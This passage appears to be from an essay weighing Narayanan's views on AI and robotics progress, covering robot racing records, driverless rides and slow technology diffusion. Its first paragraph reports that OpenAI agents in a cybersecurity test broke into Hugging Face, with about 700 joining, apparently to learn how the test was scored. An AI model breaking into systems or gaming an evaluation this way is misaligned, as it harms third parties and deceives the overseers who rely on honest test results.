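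Narayanan may be right that superhuman reasoning in open-ended work is further off than many people think, but AI can cause harm without it. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR found that about 700 agents had joined the attack, apparently to learn how the test was scored (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...*, August 2026).

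Narayanan's warning about robots looks stronger after 2026. Within a year, robots went from finishing a half marathon far behind the best human runners to beating the human record. Someone who had relied on Moravec's paradox would have been unprepared for that, or for half a million driverless rides a week. Narayanan argues that a breakthrough in robotics could come as suddenly as the one in computer vision did in 2012. The evolutionary argument doesn't rule this out, because it implies that movement is harder than language but not how many more years of work it will take.

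There may still be good reasons to expect robots to change work slowly. Narayanan stresses that new technology takes a long time to spread. Electric power, for example, took 40 years to replace steam in factories. Chatbots spread much faster because people already had phones and computers to run them on, and more than a billion people were using AI four years after ChatGPT's release. A robot plumber would have to be manufactured, paid for and repaired, and someone would have to be liable for any damage it caused. Plumbers may therefore have some years to prepare, even if robots become dexterous sooner than Erdil expects.
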